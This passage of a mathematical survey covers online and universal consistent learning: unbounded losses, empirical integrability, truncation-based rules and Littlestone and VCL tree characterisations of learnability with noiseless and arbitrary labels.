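3. For each candidate, it computes the learner's total expected loss since the candidate joined, minus the candidate's own loss over the same rounds. The candidate's weight is the exponential of this lead times $1/(4\sqrt t)$.
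4. It predicts a candidate drawn with probability proportional to its weight.

In round 10,000, for example, there are at most ten candidates, and no two of them are more than about 18.4 apart. Candidates far from the start enter later, so the learner has a long record before it faces larger differences in loss.

Almost surely, there is a random round from which point on the learner's total loss since any candidate joined exceeds that candidate's loss over the same rounds by at most $3\sqrt t\,\ln^2 t$. Averaged over all $t$ rounds, this bound is about 0.57 per round after a million rounds and 0.10 after a hundred million.

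For any value $y$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some value on the list is within $\varepsilon$ of $y$. This value joins after finitely many rounds, and by the triangle inequality its average loss exceeds that of $y$ by at most $\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ is arbitrary, the learner's long-run excess over $y$ is at most zero. Because the same countable list works for every $y$, this bound almost surely holds for all $y$ at once.

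Under FS, the rule that runs separate copies also competes with every measurable function at once, with probability one, because only the function's values at finitely many inputs matter. No rule can do this in the earlier example, where inputs are uniform and labels are coin tosses.

### Squared error

Under squared error on the real line, adversarial mean estimation is impossible. Blanchard and Jaillet use the responses $Y_t = \pm M_t$, where a fair coin toss decides each sign and

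$$M_t = 2^{4^t}.$$

Each size $M_t$ is the fourth power of the one before. If $Y_t = M_t$ and the learner predicts zero or a negative number, its loss is at least $M_t^2$. The constant prediction 1 has loss $(M_t - 1)^2$, so the learner's loss is larger by at least $2M_t - 1$. If $Y_t = -M_t$ and the learner predicts zero or a positive number, the same gap holds against the constant prediction $-1$.

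The table shows the extra loss from predicting 0 instead of 1 when the response is positive.

| Round | Response | Extra absolute error | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 31 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 1 | 131,071 |
| 3 | about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | 1 | about $3.7 \times 10^{19}$ |

The learner's lead from earlier rounds is too small to offset such an error. Before round 3, its lead over either constant is at most that constant's total loss, which is no more than $17^2 + 65{,}537^2$, or about 4.3 billion. The imbalance grows in later rounds.

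Since the signs are fair coin tosses, each prediction is zero or has the wrong sign with probability at least 1/2, whatever the learner does. This almost surely happens infinitely often, so at least one of the constants 1 and $-1$ has the correct sign in infinitely many of these rounds. The learner's average excess over that constant exceeds every bound infinitely often. Arbitrary responses can therefore defeat every rule even when they do not react to the predictions.

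For responses between 0 and 1, squared error is the easier of the two losses, with regret of order $\ln T$ instead of $\sqrt T$. When the responses are unbounded, learning with squared error becomes impossible, because shifting the prediction by a fixed amount changes the loss more when the response is farther away. The same is true of every loss $|\hat y - Y|^\alpha$ with $\alpha > 1$, since a shift of one unit changes the loss by about $\alpha M^{\alpha-1}$ when the response has size $M$. The impossibility also holds in Euclidean spaces of any dimension.

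Independent draws can cause the same failure. Let each response have a random sign and a size that exceeds $y$ with probability $1/\log_2 y$ for every $y \ge 2$. Then, infinitely often, a new response far exceeds in size the sum of the squares of all earlier ones, and the argument above applies. This is why the rule for independent noisy responses needs a finite expected loss under squared error. Blanchard and colleagues state their theorem without this condition, but when the expected loss is infinite, their proof compares two infinite averages, which does not determine the difference between them.

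Learning is still possible under some power losses. Blanchard and Jaillet measure the distance between two real numbers by the square root of their ordinary distance, which also satisfies the triangle inequality. The square of this distance is a power loss, but it equals the absolute error, for which mean estimation is possible. With an exponent of 1.5, the loss is $|\hat y - Y|^{0.75}$, which is again a metric. Any exponent above 2 gives the ordinary distance raised to a power above 1, and then no input sequence is learnable. Whether learning is possible therefore depends on the starting distance as well as the exponent.

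## Unbounded losses when large responses are rare

In the previous section, the adversary defeats every learner by making the responses grow as fast as it likes. Insurance claims also have no fixed maximum, but very large ones are rare. Classical theorems for unbounded losses assume that large responses are rare in this way. Blanchard and colleagues cite results that require a finite variance for i.i.d. responses and a finite fourth moment for stationary ergodic ones. Other sequences may have no single distribution whose moments we could bound, so the condition has to apply to the long-run behaviour of the responses themselves.

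### A bounded average is not enough

The natural candidate is a bounded average size. For some default value $y_0$, such as 0, it requires that, almost surely,

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \ell(y_0, Y_t) < \infty.$$

Blanchard and colleagues asked whether, for noiseless responses that satisfy this condition, a single rule could succeed under every SMV sequence. The following example shows that none can. The input is a new point $x_k$ in round $2^k$, for each $k \ge 1$, and $x_0$ in every other round. The loss is absolute error, and $f^*(x_0) = 0$. For each $k \ge 1$, a fair coin toss before the first round decides whether $f^*(x_k)$ is 0 or $2^k$.

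If $2^k \le T < 2^{k+1}$, the responses through round $T$ add up to at most $1 + 2 + \dots + 2^k < 2T$, so their average stays below 2. But the learner cannot predict the new coins, so its average loss almost surely rises to at least 1/2 infinitely often, as it did under the doubling sequence with the same values.

Under the doubling sequence, the response $2^k$ could last for $2^k$ rounds, so the average response was unbounded. Here each large response occurs only once. Even a small bound on the average response does not guarantee that the average loss converges to zero. If the possible values are 0 and $2^k/100$, the average response stays below 0.02, but the learner's average loss returns to at least 0.005 infinitely often.

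In this example, only 14 of the first 10,000 rounds bring a new point, and the relative frequency of every set converges, to 1 if the set contains $x_0$ and to 0 otherwise. Blanchard and Jaillet use a construction of this kind for every infinite input space and every unbounded near-metric loss on a separable value space. They choose values $y_k$ with $\ell(y_0, y_k) \ge 2^k$ and delay the $k$-th new point until the round number reaches about the sum of the first $k$ of these losses. They prove that no rule is consistent for every input sequence with convergent relative frequencies and all noiseless responses with a bounded average. All these sequences satisfy CS, and therefore SMV, so the result is stronger than the question of Blanchard and colleagues requires. The proof needs only one fixed input sequence, so even a rule designed for that sequence fails.

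### Empirical integrability

In the example, the average stays bounded although nearly all of it comes from ever larger responses. Blanchard and Jaillet's condition excludes this. Responses are empirically integrable if there is a value $y_0$ such that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is almost surely a cut-off $M$ with

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \ell(y_0, Y_t)\,\mathbf 1\{\ell(y_0, Y_t) \ge M\} \ \le\ \varepsilon.$$

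The cut-off may depend on $\varepsilon$ and on how the random responses turn out. If the condition holds for one $y_0$, it holds for every $y_0$. Against an adversary who reacts to the learner, the condition must hold whatever the learner predicts.

The next table applies a cut-off of 1,000 to the example, for the case in which every coin selects the larger value.

| Round | New response | Average response so far | Part of the average from responses of at least 1,000 |
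|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 512 | 1.998 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 1.999 | 1 |
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 2.000 | 1.875 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 2.000 | 1.999 |

A higher cut-off only delays the rise. With random coins, the response in round $2^k$ is $2^k$ for infinitely many $k$, and each such response alone adds 1 to the average at that round. So no cut-off works for any $\varepsilon < 1$.

Slightly smaller responses satisfy the condition. Suppose the larger value in round $2^k$ is $2^k/k$ for $k \ge 1$. The responses are still unbounded, but their average over the first 8,192 rounds is at most about 0.17. The average tends to zero, so a learner that always predicts 0 succeeds.

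Bounded losses satisfy the condition, because no response contributes to the sum once $M$ exceeds the largest possible loss. The condition also holds if, for some power $p > 1$, the long-run average of $\ell(y_0, Y_t)^p$ is at most a finite $B$. Responses beyond the cut-off $M$ then contribute at most $B/M^{p-1}$, since a loss $\ell \ge M$ is at most $\ell^p/M^{p-1}$. With $p = 2$ and $B = 100$, a cut-off of 1,000 limits the contribution to at most 0.1.

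For stationary responses, a finite first moment $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(y_0, Y_1)$ is enough. If the responses are also ergodic, the average in the definition converges to its expected value, as for i.i.d. responses, and this limit tends to zero as $M$ grows. Blanchard and Jaillet's proof uses this limit for all stationary responses, but without ergodicity the limit can be random. For example, suppose every response equals the same random number $S \ge 0$, which has a finite mean. The average contribution is $S$ if $S \ge M$ and zero otherwise. The result still holds because any cut-off above $S$ works and the definition allows the cut-off to depend on $S$.

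Blanchard and Jaillet call their condition "essentially" necessary. The constant input sequence is an exception under absolute error, because mean estimation then succeeds whatever the responses are.

### Truncating the responses

Empirical integrability allows a learner to reuse the rules for bounded losses. Take a metric loss and let $D(M)$ be the left-hand side of the condition, the long-run contribution of responses at distance $M$ or more from $y_0$. For a fixed cut-off $M$, the argument has four steps:

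1. Replace every response at distance $M$ or more from $y_0$ by $y_0$ itself. The remaining responses lie in a ball around $y_0$, on which the loss is bounded.
2. Run a rule for bounded losses on the truncated responses. In the long run, it does at least as well on them as any fixed function with values in the ball.
3. Add the learner's cost of truncation. By the triangle inequality, replacing $Y_t$ by $y_0$ changes the loss of any prediction by at most $\ell(y_0, Y_t)$, so the average cost is at most $D(M)$ in the long run.
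4. Compare with an arbitrary function $f$, which may take values far outside the ball. Truncate these values to $y_0$ too. If the true response is closer than $M/2$ to $y_0$, it is also closer to $y_0$ than to any value at distance $M$ or more, so truncating $f$ can only help. The other responses add at most $D(M/2)$.

The learner's long-run excess over $f$ is therefore at most $D(M) + D(M/2)$. If the long-run average of the squared distances is at most 100, this bound is at most $100/M + 200/M$, which is 0.1 for $M = 3{,}000$. The same argument works for power losses, with larger constants.

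The learner does not know which cut-off it needs, and any fixed cut-off may leave some excess. Blanchard and Jaillet therefore run one rule for each whole number $M$ and choose among them with a variant of Hedge. For a metric loss, the rule with cut-off $M$ becomes a candidate in round $\lceil e^M \rceil$. In comparing candidates in round $t$, the combined rule treats any response at distance $\ln t$ or more from $y_0$ as $y_0$. No loss in the comparison then exceeds $2\ln t$, and from some random round on, the total loss from choosing among the cut-offs is at most $3\sqrt t\,\ln^2 t$, as in mean estimation. Because the cut-off $\ln t$ eventually exceeds every fixed $M$, the long-run excess it leaves is at most $D(M)$ for every $M$, and is therefore zero.

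This schedule is so slow that the rule with $M = 3{,}000$ joins in a round whose number has 1,303 digits. If we measure the responses in thousands, the cut-off becomes 3 and the rule joins in round 21, but the bound on the loss from choosing becomes a thousand times larger. It then takes more than a quadrillion rounds to fall to 0.1 per round.

For value spaces in which only CS sequences are learnable, Blanchard and Jaillet build the truncation into a single version of Hedge on a countable list of functions. With a metric loss, the algorithm adds functions on the same schedule as the candidate values in mean estimation. Each function takes finitely many values, so the algorithm eventually adds them all.

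### Why 2C1NN needs no change

With noiseless responses, the 2C1NN rule handles large values without truncation. It chooses which input to copy without using the responses, so truncating them would not change that choice. Because it copies each point at most twice, a large response can add to the loss only when it first appears and at most twice after that.

Under a metric loss, this gives

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \ell(\hat Y_t, Y_t)\ \le\ 3\,D(M)\qquad\text{for every } M.$$

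The average loss on the truncated responses tends to zero under every SMV sequence, so it does not appear. Since $D(M)$ can be made as small as desired, the loss on the original responses also tends to zero. The cut-off is used only in the proof, so there is nothing to tune or combine.

### What becomes learnable

Under empirical integrability, the results for bounded losses also hold for unbounded losses. The table compares which input sequences are learnable when the unbounded loss is a metric or a power of a metric.

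| Responses | Value space | Learnable without limits on the responses | Learnable with empirical integrability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | Any separable space | FS | SMV |
| Adversarial | Every ball has F-TiME | FS or none | SMV |
| Adversarial | Some ball lacks F-TiME | FS or none | CS |

Each setting in the last column has an optimistically universal rule. For noiseless responses, this rule is 2C1NN, which also works for every other near-metric loss.

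The condition concerns balls because truncation moves all responses into a ball, where a rule for bounded losses can be used. The real line lacks F-TiME, since for any fixed horizon a large enough error in the first round can dominate the average. But every ball in it is an interval, which is totally bounded and so has F-TiME. Under squared error on the real line, empirical integrability thus enlarges the set of learnable sequences from none to all of SMV, even with adversarial responses. If some ball lacks F-TiME, an adversary can keep all responses inside it. These responses are bounded, and hence empirically integrable, so the impossibility result for bounded losses applies and learning requires CS.

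### Squared error on stationary data

Stationary inputs satisfy CS. Under squared error, $\ell(0, Y) = Y^2$, so stationary responses with a finite second moment are empirically integrable. Blanchard and Jaillet conclude that their rule is consistent on every stationary ergodic process of pairs $(X_t, Y_t)$ with $\mathbb{E}[Y_1^2] < \infty$, which matches the classical condition for i.i.d. pairs. By contrast, they report that the theorem in Györfi and Ottucsák's *Sequential Prediction of Unbounded Stationary Time Series* (2007) requires $\mathbb{E}[Y_1^4] < \infty$. The second-moment condition covers more heavy-tailed data. For example, if $|Y|$ exceeds $y$ with probability $1/y^3$ for all $y \ge 1$, its second moment is 3 but its fourth is infinite.

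The two theorems, however, use different standards of comparison. Györfi and Ottucsák combine several simple predictors and show that the combination's average squared error converges to that of the Bayes predictor. This predictor may use the whole infinite past of inputs and responses, and no strategy has a lower average squared error in the long run (Györfi, 2009, *Nonparametric sequential prediction of stationary time series*). Blanchard and Jaillet compare their rule only with fixed functions of the current input.

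Suppose the input never changes and the response is 1 or −1, and it switches sign with probability 0.1 each round. The best fixed prediction is 0, which has an average squared error of 1. Predicting 0.8 times the last response lowers that error to 0.36. A learner can close this particular gap by adding the last response to its input. Adding the last $k$ responses lets it compete with every function of them.

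The second-moment condition was also less new than Blanchard and Jaillet suggest when they write that, to their knowledge, it relaxes the conditions of all past work. Morvai and Weiss (2011), in *Nonparametric Sequential Prediction for Stationary Processes*, had already reached the Bayes predictor's average squared error under a finite second moment, for real-valued series without separate inputs. Their method predicts the next value like this:

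1. It rounds the most recent values and finds the last earlier occurrence of the same pattern.
2. It records the value that followed that occurrence.
3. It extends the pattern back to include the occurrence it has just found, rounds more finely and searches again, until the data run out.
4. It predicts the average of the recorded values.

For every $p > 1$, the same method works for all stationary ergodic series with a finite $p$-th moment, meaning that the average $p$-th power of the distance between its predictions and the conditional means given the observed past tends to zero. For $p = 1$, a finite $\mathbb{E}[|Y|\log^+|Y|]$ is sufficient, where $\log^+$ is the positive part of the logarithm, but a finite mean is not. Morvai and Weiss show that for any method that succeeds on all bounded ergodic series, there is an ergodic series with a finite mean on which the average distance between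 its predictions and the conditional means is unbounded.

This is consistent with Blanchard and Jaillet's result that a finite first moment is enough under absolute error. Morvai and Weiss construct a series with a finite mean whose conditional means, given the observed past, have an unbounded long-run average. Even a forecaster who knew the distribution and predicted these means would have an unbounded average absolute error. The best prediction under absolute error is a conditional median, which rare large values affect much less than the mean.

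## When the adversary also picks the inputs

If the adversary picks the inputs as well as the responses, as spammers do, it can make every input new. No rule can then compete with all measurable functions, but a learner can still compete with the functions in a limited class $\mathcal H$ that its designer fixes in advance. The labels may be arbitrary or noiseless, which now means that some function in $\mathcal H$ fits them all.

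### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

With two labels, a class shatters a set of inputs if its functions label the set in every possible way. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest one. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning from i.i.d. inputs, but an adversary can choose each input after seeing how the learner handled the earlier ones.

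The Littlestone dimension accounts for this by replacing the set with a binary tree. Each internal node has an input, and the two branches below it are labeled 0 and 1. The class shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some function in the class gives each input on the path the label of the branch taken there. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no deepest one. It is at least the VC dimension, because a shattered set becomes a shattered tree if all nodes on the same level have the same input. It is at most $\log_2|\mathcal H|$, because shattering a complete tree of depth $d$ requires $2^d$ different functions.

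The two dimensions can differ greatly. For each $a$ in $[0,1]$, let the threshold function $h_a$ equal 1 for inputs $x \ge a$ and 0 for smaller inputs. The class of these functions has VC dimension 1. It shatters the point 1/2 but no pair of points, because no threshold function labels the smaller input 1 and the larger one 0.

To find the Littlestone dimension, we build a tree of inputs with 1/2 at the root. The label 1 means that $a \le 1/2$, so the next input is 1/4. The label 0 means that $a > 1/2$, so the next input is 3/4. If we keep halving, every path of length $d$ leaves an interval of thresholds of length $2^{-d}$, so the class shatters trees of every depth and its Littlestone dimension is infinite.

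### A binary search that never ends

An adversary can walk down this tree and always give the label that the learner did not predict. The table shows the first rounds against the nearest-neighbour rule, which in this run predicts 0 first and breaks ties in favour of the latest input.

| Round | Input | Prediction | True label | Thresholds that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | from 0 to 0.5 |
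| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | above 0.25, up to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0 | 1 | above 0.25, up to 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 1 | 0 | above 0.3125, up to 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.34375 | 0 | 1 | above 0.3125, up to 0.34375 |

The learner is wrong in every round, yet the threshold 1/3 fits all the labels, however long the game lasts. Against a randomised learner, the adversary can toss a fair coin to choose each label, so the learner is wrong in half the rounds on average. Some threshold still fits all the labels after any number of rounds.

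This attack needs inputs with ever more precision. If inputs are 64-bit numbers, there are only $2^{64}$ distinct thresholds. A learner that predicts with the majority of the remaining thresholds rules out at least half of them with each error, so it makes at most 64 errors.

### The standard optimal algorithm

A majority vote makes no sense for an infinite class. Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm (1988) compares dimensions instead of counting functions:

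1. It keeps the set $V$ of all functions in $\mathcal H$ that fit the labels so far.
2. When a new input arrives, it splits $V$ into the functions that give the input the label 0 and those that give it the label 1.
3. It predicts the label whose part has the larger Littlestone dimension.

Suppose $V$ has dimension $d$. The two parts cannot both have dimension $d$, because the new input could then be the root of a shattered tree of depth $d+1$. Whenever the algorithm errs, the remaining part has dimension below $d$. With noiseless labels, the number of errors is therefore at most the Littlestone dimension of $\mathcal H$.

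No deterministic rule has a better bound, since an adversary can walk down a shattered tree of depth $d$ and force $d$ errors. If the adversary walks down the same tree at random, a randomised learner makes at least $d/2$ errors on average. So with noiseless labels, a learner can guarantee a fixed limit on its errors exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite.

Linear classifiers include thresholds, so their Littlestone dimension is infinite too. It becomes finite if the classifier must separate the two labels by a margin. For example, if inputs and weight vectors have length at most 1 and the margin is 0.1, the Littlestone dimension is at most 100, however many coordinates the inputs have.

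### From noiseless to arbitrary labels

If the labels are arbitrary, a single misleading label can remove the best function from $V$. *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) solves this by running Hedge on many copies of the standard optimal algorithm. Each copy, called an expert, corresponds to a set $J$ of at most $d$ of the game's $T$ rounds, where $d$ is the Littlestone dimension of the class. The expert runs the algorithm, reverses its prediction in the rounds in $J$, and then treats its own predictions as the true labels.

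To see why this works, take any function $h$ in the class. If the labels were $h(X_t)$, the standard optimal algorithm would err in at most $d$ rounds. The expert whose set $J$ consists of these rounds predicts $h(X_t)$ every time. The experts thus imitate every function in the class, even if the class is infinite. Their number is at most $(eT/d)^d$ for $T \ge d$, so Hedge's bound gives an expected regret of at most

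$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,T \ln(eT/d)}{2}}.$$

Running all the experts is usually infeasible. With $d = 5$ and 10,000 rounds, there are about $8 \times 10^{17}$ of them.

For the lower bound, Ben-David and colleagues divide the $T$ rounds into $d$ blocks and walk down a shattered tree, staying at each node for one block. Fair coin tosses determine the labels, so every learner errs half the time on average. At the end of each block, the walk follows the label that occurred more often. Because the tree is shattered, some function in the class gives every input on the path its more frequent label. In a block of $k$ rounds, this function makes on average at least $\sqrt{k/8}$ fewer errors than the learner, which adds up to at least $\sqrt{dT/8}$ over all blocks.

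A finite Littlestone dimension is therefore necessary and sufficient for learning from both noiseless and arbitrary labels, but the number of excess errors differs. Ben-David and colleagues also study an intermediate case, in which a function in the class generates the labels and random noise flips each one independently, with a probability below a known limit that is less than 1/2. The next table gives upper bounds on the expected excess errors for $d = 5$.

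| Labels | After 10,000 rounds | After a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | 5 | 5 |
| Independent noise, at most 20% | 206 | 321 |
| Arbitrary | 454 | 5,670 |

With independent noise, the bound grows only like $\ln T$. It also limits the number of rounds in which the learner's predictions differ from the true function. After a million rounds, the user may have given about 200,000 wrong labels, but the learner's predictions differ from the correct labels in at most 321 rounds on average.

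### Removing the logarithm

The upper and lower bounds for arbitrary labels differ by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln T}$. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) closed this gap by proving that the optimal regret is of order $\sqrt{dT}$. The proof relies on a sampling problem in which an adversary presents items one at a time and a sampler decides whether to keep each one. The adversary sees each decision before choosing the next item. The sampler's goal is a sample in which every set from a given family has nearly the same frequency as in the whole stream.

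If the family consists of half-lines, which correspond to thresholds, the adversary can make the sample unrepresentative by choosing every later item to be larger than each item the sampler keeps and smaller than each item it rejects. The sample then contains exactly the smallest items in the stream. Alon and colleagues proved that a sample of fixed size can represent streams of any length exactly when the family has finite Littlestone dimension $d$. For an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, a random sample of order $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ items is enough.

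The link between sampling and regret is the sequential Rademacher complexity, which Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010) introduced in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*. It measures how well the functions in a class can match random noise:

$$\mathcal R_T(\mathcal H) = \sup_{\text{trees}}\ \mathbb E\left[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_{t=1}^T \epsilon_t\, h(x_t)\right].$$

Here $\epsilon_1, \ldots, \epsilon_T$ are independent fair signs, and a tree determines each input $x_t$ from the earlier signs. On the binary-search tree, some threshold equals 1 on exactly the rounds where the sign is positive, so the expected sum after 10,000 rounds is 5,000. If we fix 10,000 distinct inputs before drawing the signs, the expected sum for the best threshold is only about 80.

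For real-valued predictions, regret is controlled by a counterpart of the Littlestone dimension at each scale $\gamma > 0$, called the sequential fat-shattering dimension. In its definition, every node of the tree carries an input and a reference value. For each path, some function must lie at least $\gamma/2$ above the reference value wherever the path turns one way and at least $\gamma/2$ below it wherever the path turns the other way. *From learnable objects to learnable random objects* (2025) recounts that functions with values in $[0,1]$ can be learned with arbitrary responses exactly when this dimension is finite at every scale. Under absolute error, if the dimension at scale $\gamma$ is $d \le T$, the coin-tossing argument for labels gives a regret of at least $\gamma\sqrt{dT/8}$.

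### Finitely many errors without a fixed limit

Each of these bounds holds for all sequences. More classes become learnable if the number of errors must be finite but may depend on the sequence. One example is the class of thresholds at the natural numbers, with natural numbers as inputs. Its Littlestone dimension is again infinite, because a binary search among $2^d$ thresholds gives a tree of depth $d$. But a learner can predict 0 until it sees an input with the label 1. If this input is 1,000, only 1,000 thresholds remain, and a majority vote among them makes at most nine further errors. The learner therefore makes finitely many errors on every sequence, although no single bound holds for all sequences.

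A class has an infinite Littlestone tree if there is one tree of infinite depth in which every finite path fits some function in the class. Binary search gives such a tree for thresholds on $[0,1]$, but thresholds on the natural numbers have none. Whatever input $x$ is at the root, only finitely many thresholds give it the label 1, so the part of the tree below the branch labelled 1 must have finite depth.

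*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) proves that some rule makes finitely many errors on every noiseless sequence exactly when the class has no infinite Littlestone tree. The proof uses an infinite game in which, each round, an adversary names an input and a player answers with a label. The player wins as soon as no function in the class fits all the answers. If the class has an infinite Littlestone tree, the adversary can keep the player from ever winning. If it has no such tree, a theorem of Gale and Stewart gives the player a winning strategy.

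The learner always predicts the opposite of the strategy's answer. When the prediction is wrong, the true label equals that answer, and the learner advances the game by one round. Since the true labels always fit some function in the class, the player never wins, so the game can advance only finitely many times.

A class can meet this condition even if its VC dimension is infinite. For example, the inputs can be divided into disjoint blocks of 1, 2, 3, … points, with the class consisting of all functions that equal 1 only at points of a single block. This class shatters every block, and the blocks are arbitrarily large. But after the first label 1 appears in a block of $k$ points, a learner that remembers labels makes at most $k-1$ further errors.

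### Infinite VCL trees

Bousquet and colleagues introduced these trees to study i.i.d. inputs with noiseless labels. They asked how fast the expected error on a new input can fall as the number of examples $n$ grows, if the constants may depend on the distribution. For classes with at least three functions, the best possible rate is always exponential, of order $1/n$, or arbitrarily slow.

An infinite Littlestone tree rules out the exponential rate. An infinite VCL (Vapnik–Chervonenkis–Littlestone) tree, which combines the two dimensions, rules out the $1/n$ rate. Its root carries one input, and the nodes on each later level carry one more input than those on the level before. A node with $k$ inputs has $2^k$ branches, one for each way to label them, and every finite path must again fit some function in the class. Thresholds have no infinite VCL tree, because they cannot label the two inputs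 of a second-level node in all four ways.

The same trees decide what a learner can do when nothing restricts the inputs. Hanneke and Wang, in *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes*, proved two theorems for classes with two labels:

- Every input process is learnable exactly when the class has no infinite VCL tree. The rule may depend on the distribution of the process.
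- A single rule learns every input process exactly when the class has no infinite Littlestone tree.

| Largest obstacle in the class | Example | Best rate for i.i.d. inputs, noiseless labels | Every input process learnable? | One rule for all learnable processes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No infinite Littlestone tree | Thresholds on the natural numbers | $e^{-n}$ | yes | yes |
| Infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree | Thresholds on $[0,1]$ | $1/n$ | yes | no |
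| Infinite VCL tree | All measurable functions on $[0,1]$ | arbitrarily slow | no | depends on the class |

### Thresholds separate the two theorems

Suppose the adversary draws a threshold $a^*$ uniformly from $[0,1]$ and picks as inputs the successive midpoints in the binary search for it. The labels are then fair coin tosses, so every rule errs half the time on average. Therefore, for each rule, some $a^*$ gives it a long-run error rate of at least one half.

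For any particular $a^*$, however, the inputs form a fixed list, and a rule built with advance knowledge of that list can learn it, although no single rule learns every such list. Thresholds can label $T$ given points in at most $T+1$ ways. A majority vote among the labellings that still fit makes at most $\log_2(T+1)$ errors, or 13 in 10,000 rounds, and restarting the vote in ever longer blocks extends this to an unlimited game.

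An optimistically universal rule exists for the class of all measurable functions but not for the much smaller class of thresholds. Thresholds are learnable under more input processes, so a universal rule for them has to succeed under more processes. 2C1NN learns thresholds under every SMV sequence, but the binary-search lists violate SMV.

For random inputs and a general class without an infinite VCL tree, Hanneke and Wang's rule works in two stages. It first plays a version of the game with groups of inputs. After finitely many steps, this game stops at some group size $k$ and supplies, for every $k$ inputs, one labelling that no longer occurs. From then on, the labels behave like those of a class with VC dimension below $k$. In the second stage, the rule counts the sets of future inputs in the current block that the remaining functions shatter. It predicts so that each error has at least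 an even chance of halving this count. The number of errors in $T$ rounds is almost surely at most of order $T^{3/4}\sqrt{\ln T}$. The rule needs the distribution of the process because the count concerns future inputs.

If the class has an infinite VCL tree, a learner cannot guarantee that its error rate goes to zero, even if it knows all the inputs. Hanneke and Wang rearrange the tree so that, when its nodes are listed level by level, the $k$-th node has $2^{k-1}$ inputs. They present all these inputs in order and label them using a random path through the tree. Once the inputs of a node on the path have been presented, they make up about half of all rounds so far, and their labels are fair coin tosses, so every learner's expected error rate returns to at least 1/4 infinitely often.

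### What counts as noiseless

In these theorems, labels count as noiseless if every finite stretch of them fits some function in the class, even if no single function fits the whole infinite sequence. This matters for the class of thresholds at rational numbers, which also has an infinite Littlestone tree. When a binary search closes in on an irrational number, at each stage some rational threshold fits the labels so far, but no rational threshold fits the whole sequence. By Hanneke and Wang's definition, no single rule learns this class under every input process.

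If one fixed rational threshold must generate all the labels, the learner can list the rational thresholds and always predict with the first one that fits the labels so far. Each error eliminates at least one threshold, so if the true threshold is the $n$-th on the list, the learner makes at most $n-1$ errors. Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026), in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, point out that every countable class is learnable in this sense, even with adversarial inputs.

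*When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (2023) gives a corresponding result for arbitrary labels. Suppose a class is the union of classes $\mathcal H_1, \mathcal H_2, \ldots$ with finite Littlestone dimensions $d_1, d_2, \ldots$. Then a single learner has regret of order $(\sqrt{d_n} + \ln n)\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, against each function in $\mathcal H_n$, for every $n$. This result does not apply to the class of all thresholds on $[0,1]$. Any infinite set of thresholds has infinite Littlestone dimension, so each $\mathcal H_n$ could contain only finitely many thresholds, and the union would leave out most of them.

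### The same answers for arbitrary labels

Hanneke and Wang also proved that, for every class with two labels and every input process, learning is possible with arbitrary labels exactly when it is possible with noiseless ones. Likewise, such a class has an optimistically universal rule for arbitrary labels exactly when it has one for noiseless labels. The arbitrary labels may depend on the learner's earlier predictions.

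The proof extends the experts of Ben-David and colleagues to learners without a fixed limit on their errors. It uses one expert for every finite set $J$ of rounds and gives less initial weight to experts with larger or later sets. If the noiseless learner makes only $o(T)$ errors in the first $T$ rounds, the logarithm of the number of experts that matter is also $o(T)$. The regret is then of order $\sqrt{T \cdot o(T)}$, which is $o(T)$.

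The conversion can give a weak regret bound until the number of rounds is large. If the noiseless learner makes at most 100 errors in 10,000 rounds, or 1%, Hedge over all sets of up to 100 rounds has a regret bound of about 0.17 per round. For at most 1,000 errors in a million rounds, or 0.1%, the bound is about 0.06 per round.

For classes with an infinite VCL tree, some input processes are not learnable. The condition for a process to be learnable again involves a countable list of experts, which may use only the inputs. For every noiseless labelling, the best of the first $i_n$ experts must have an error rate over $n$ rounds that tends to zero, for some $i_n$ with $\ln i_n = o(n)$. An optimistically universal rule exists exactly when a single list works for all learnable processes.

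For the class of all measurable functions, this condition reduces to SMV. The condition allows a different expert to be best at each time $n$. This matters for the doubling sequence, under which no countable list contains a good approximation to every function. The sequence has visited only about $\log_2 n$ values by time $n$, so about $2n$ experts are enough to cover every labelling of them.

### More than two labels

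With more than two labels, reversing a prediction doesn't determine which label to predict instead. An expert can instead learn from the true labels in the rounds in $J$ and ignore all others. To compete with a function $h$, we choose $J$ to be the rounds in which $h$ is right and the noiseless learner errs. If that learner makes at most $M$ errors, the expert makes at most $M$ more errors than $h$.

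*Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2024) quotes the resulting regret bound, $\sqrt{TM\ln(eT/M)}$, for deterministic learners that change only after an error. *Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence* (2023) shows that the optimal regret is of order $\sqrt{dT}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the multiclass Littlestone dimension. The number of possible labels, which may be infinite, does not appear in the bound.

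Without a uniform limit on errors, infinitely many labels do change the theory. In *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning*, Hanneke and Wang (2026) consider a learner that has the whole list of inputs in advance. They found that, for noiseless labels from a countable set, the number of errors over $T$ rounds either stays finite on every sequence, grows like $\ln T$, or cannot always be kept below a fixed share of the rounds. Two-label examples of these outcomes are thresholds on the natural numbers for the first, thresholds on $[0,1]$ for the second, and the class of all functions on $[0,1]$ for the third.

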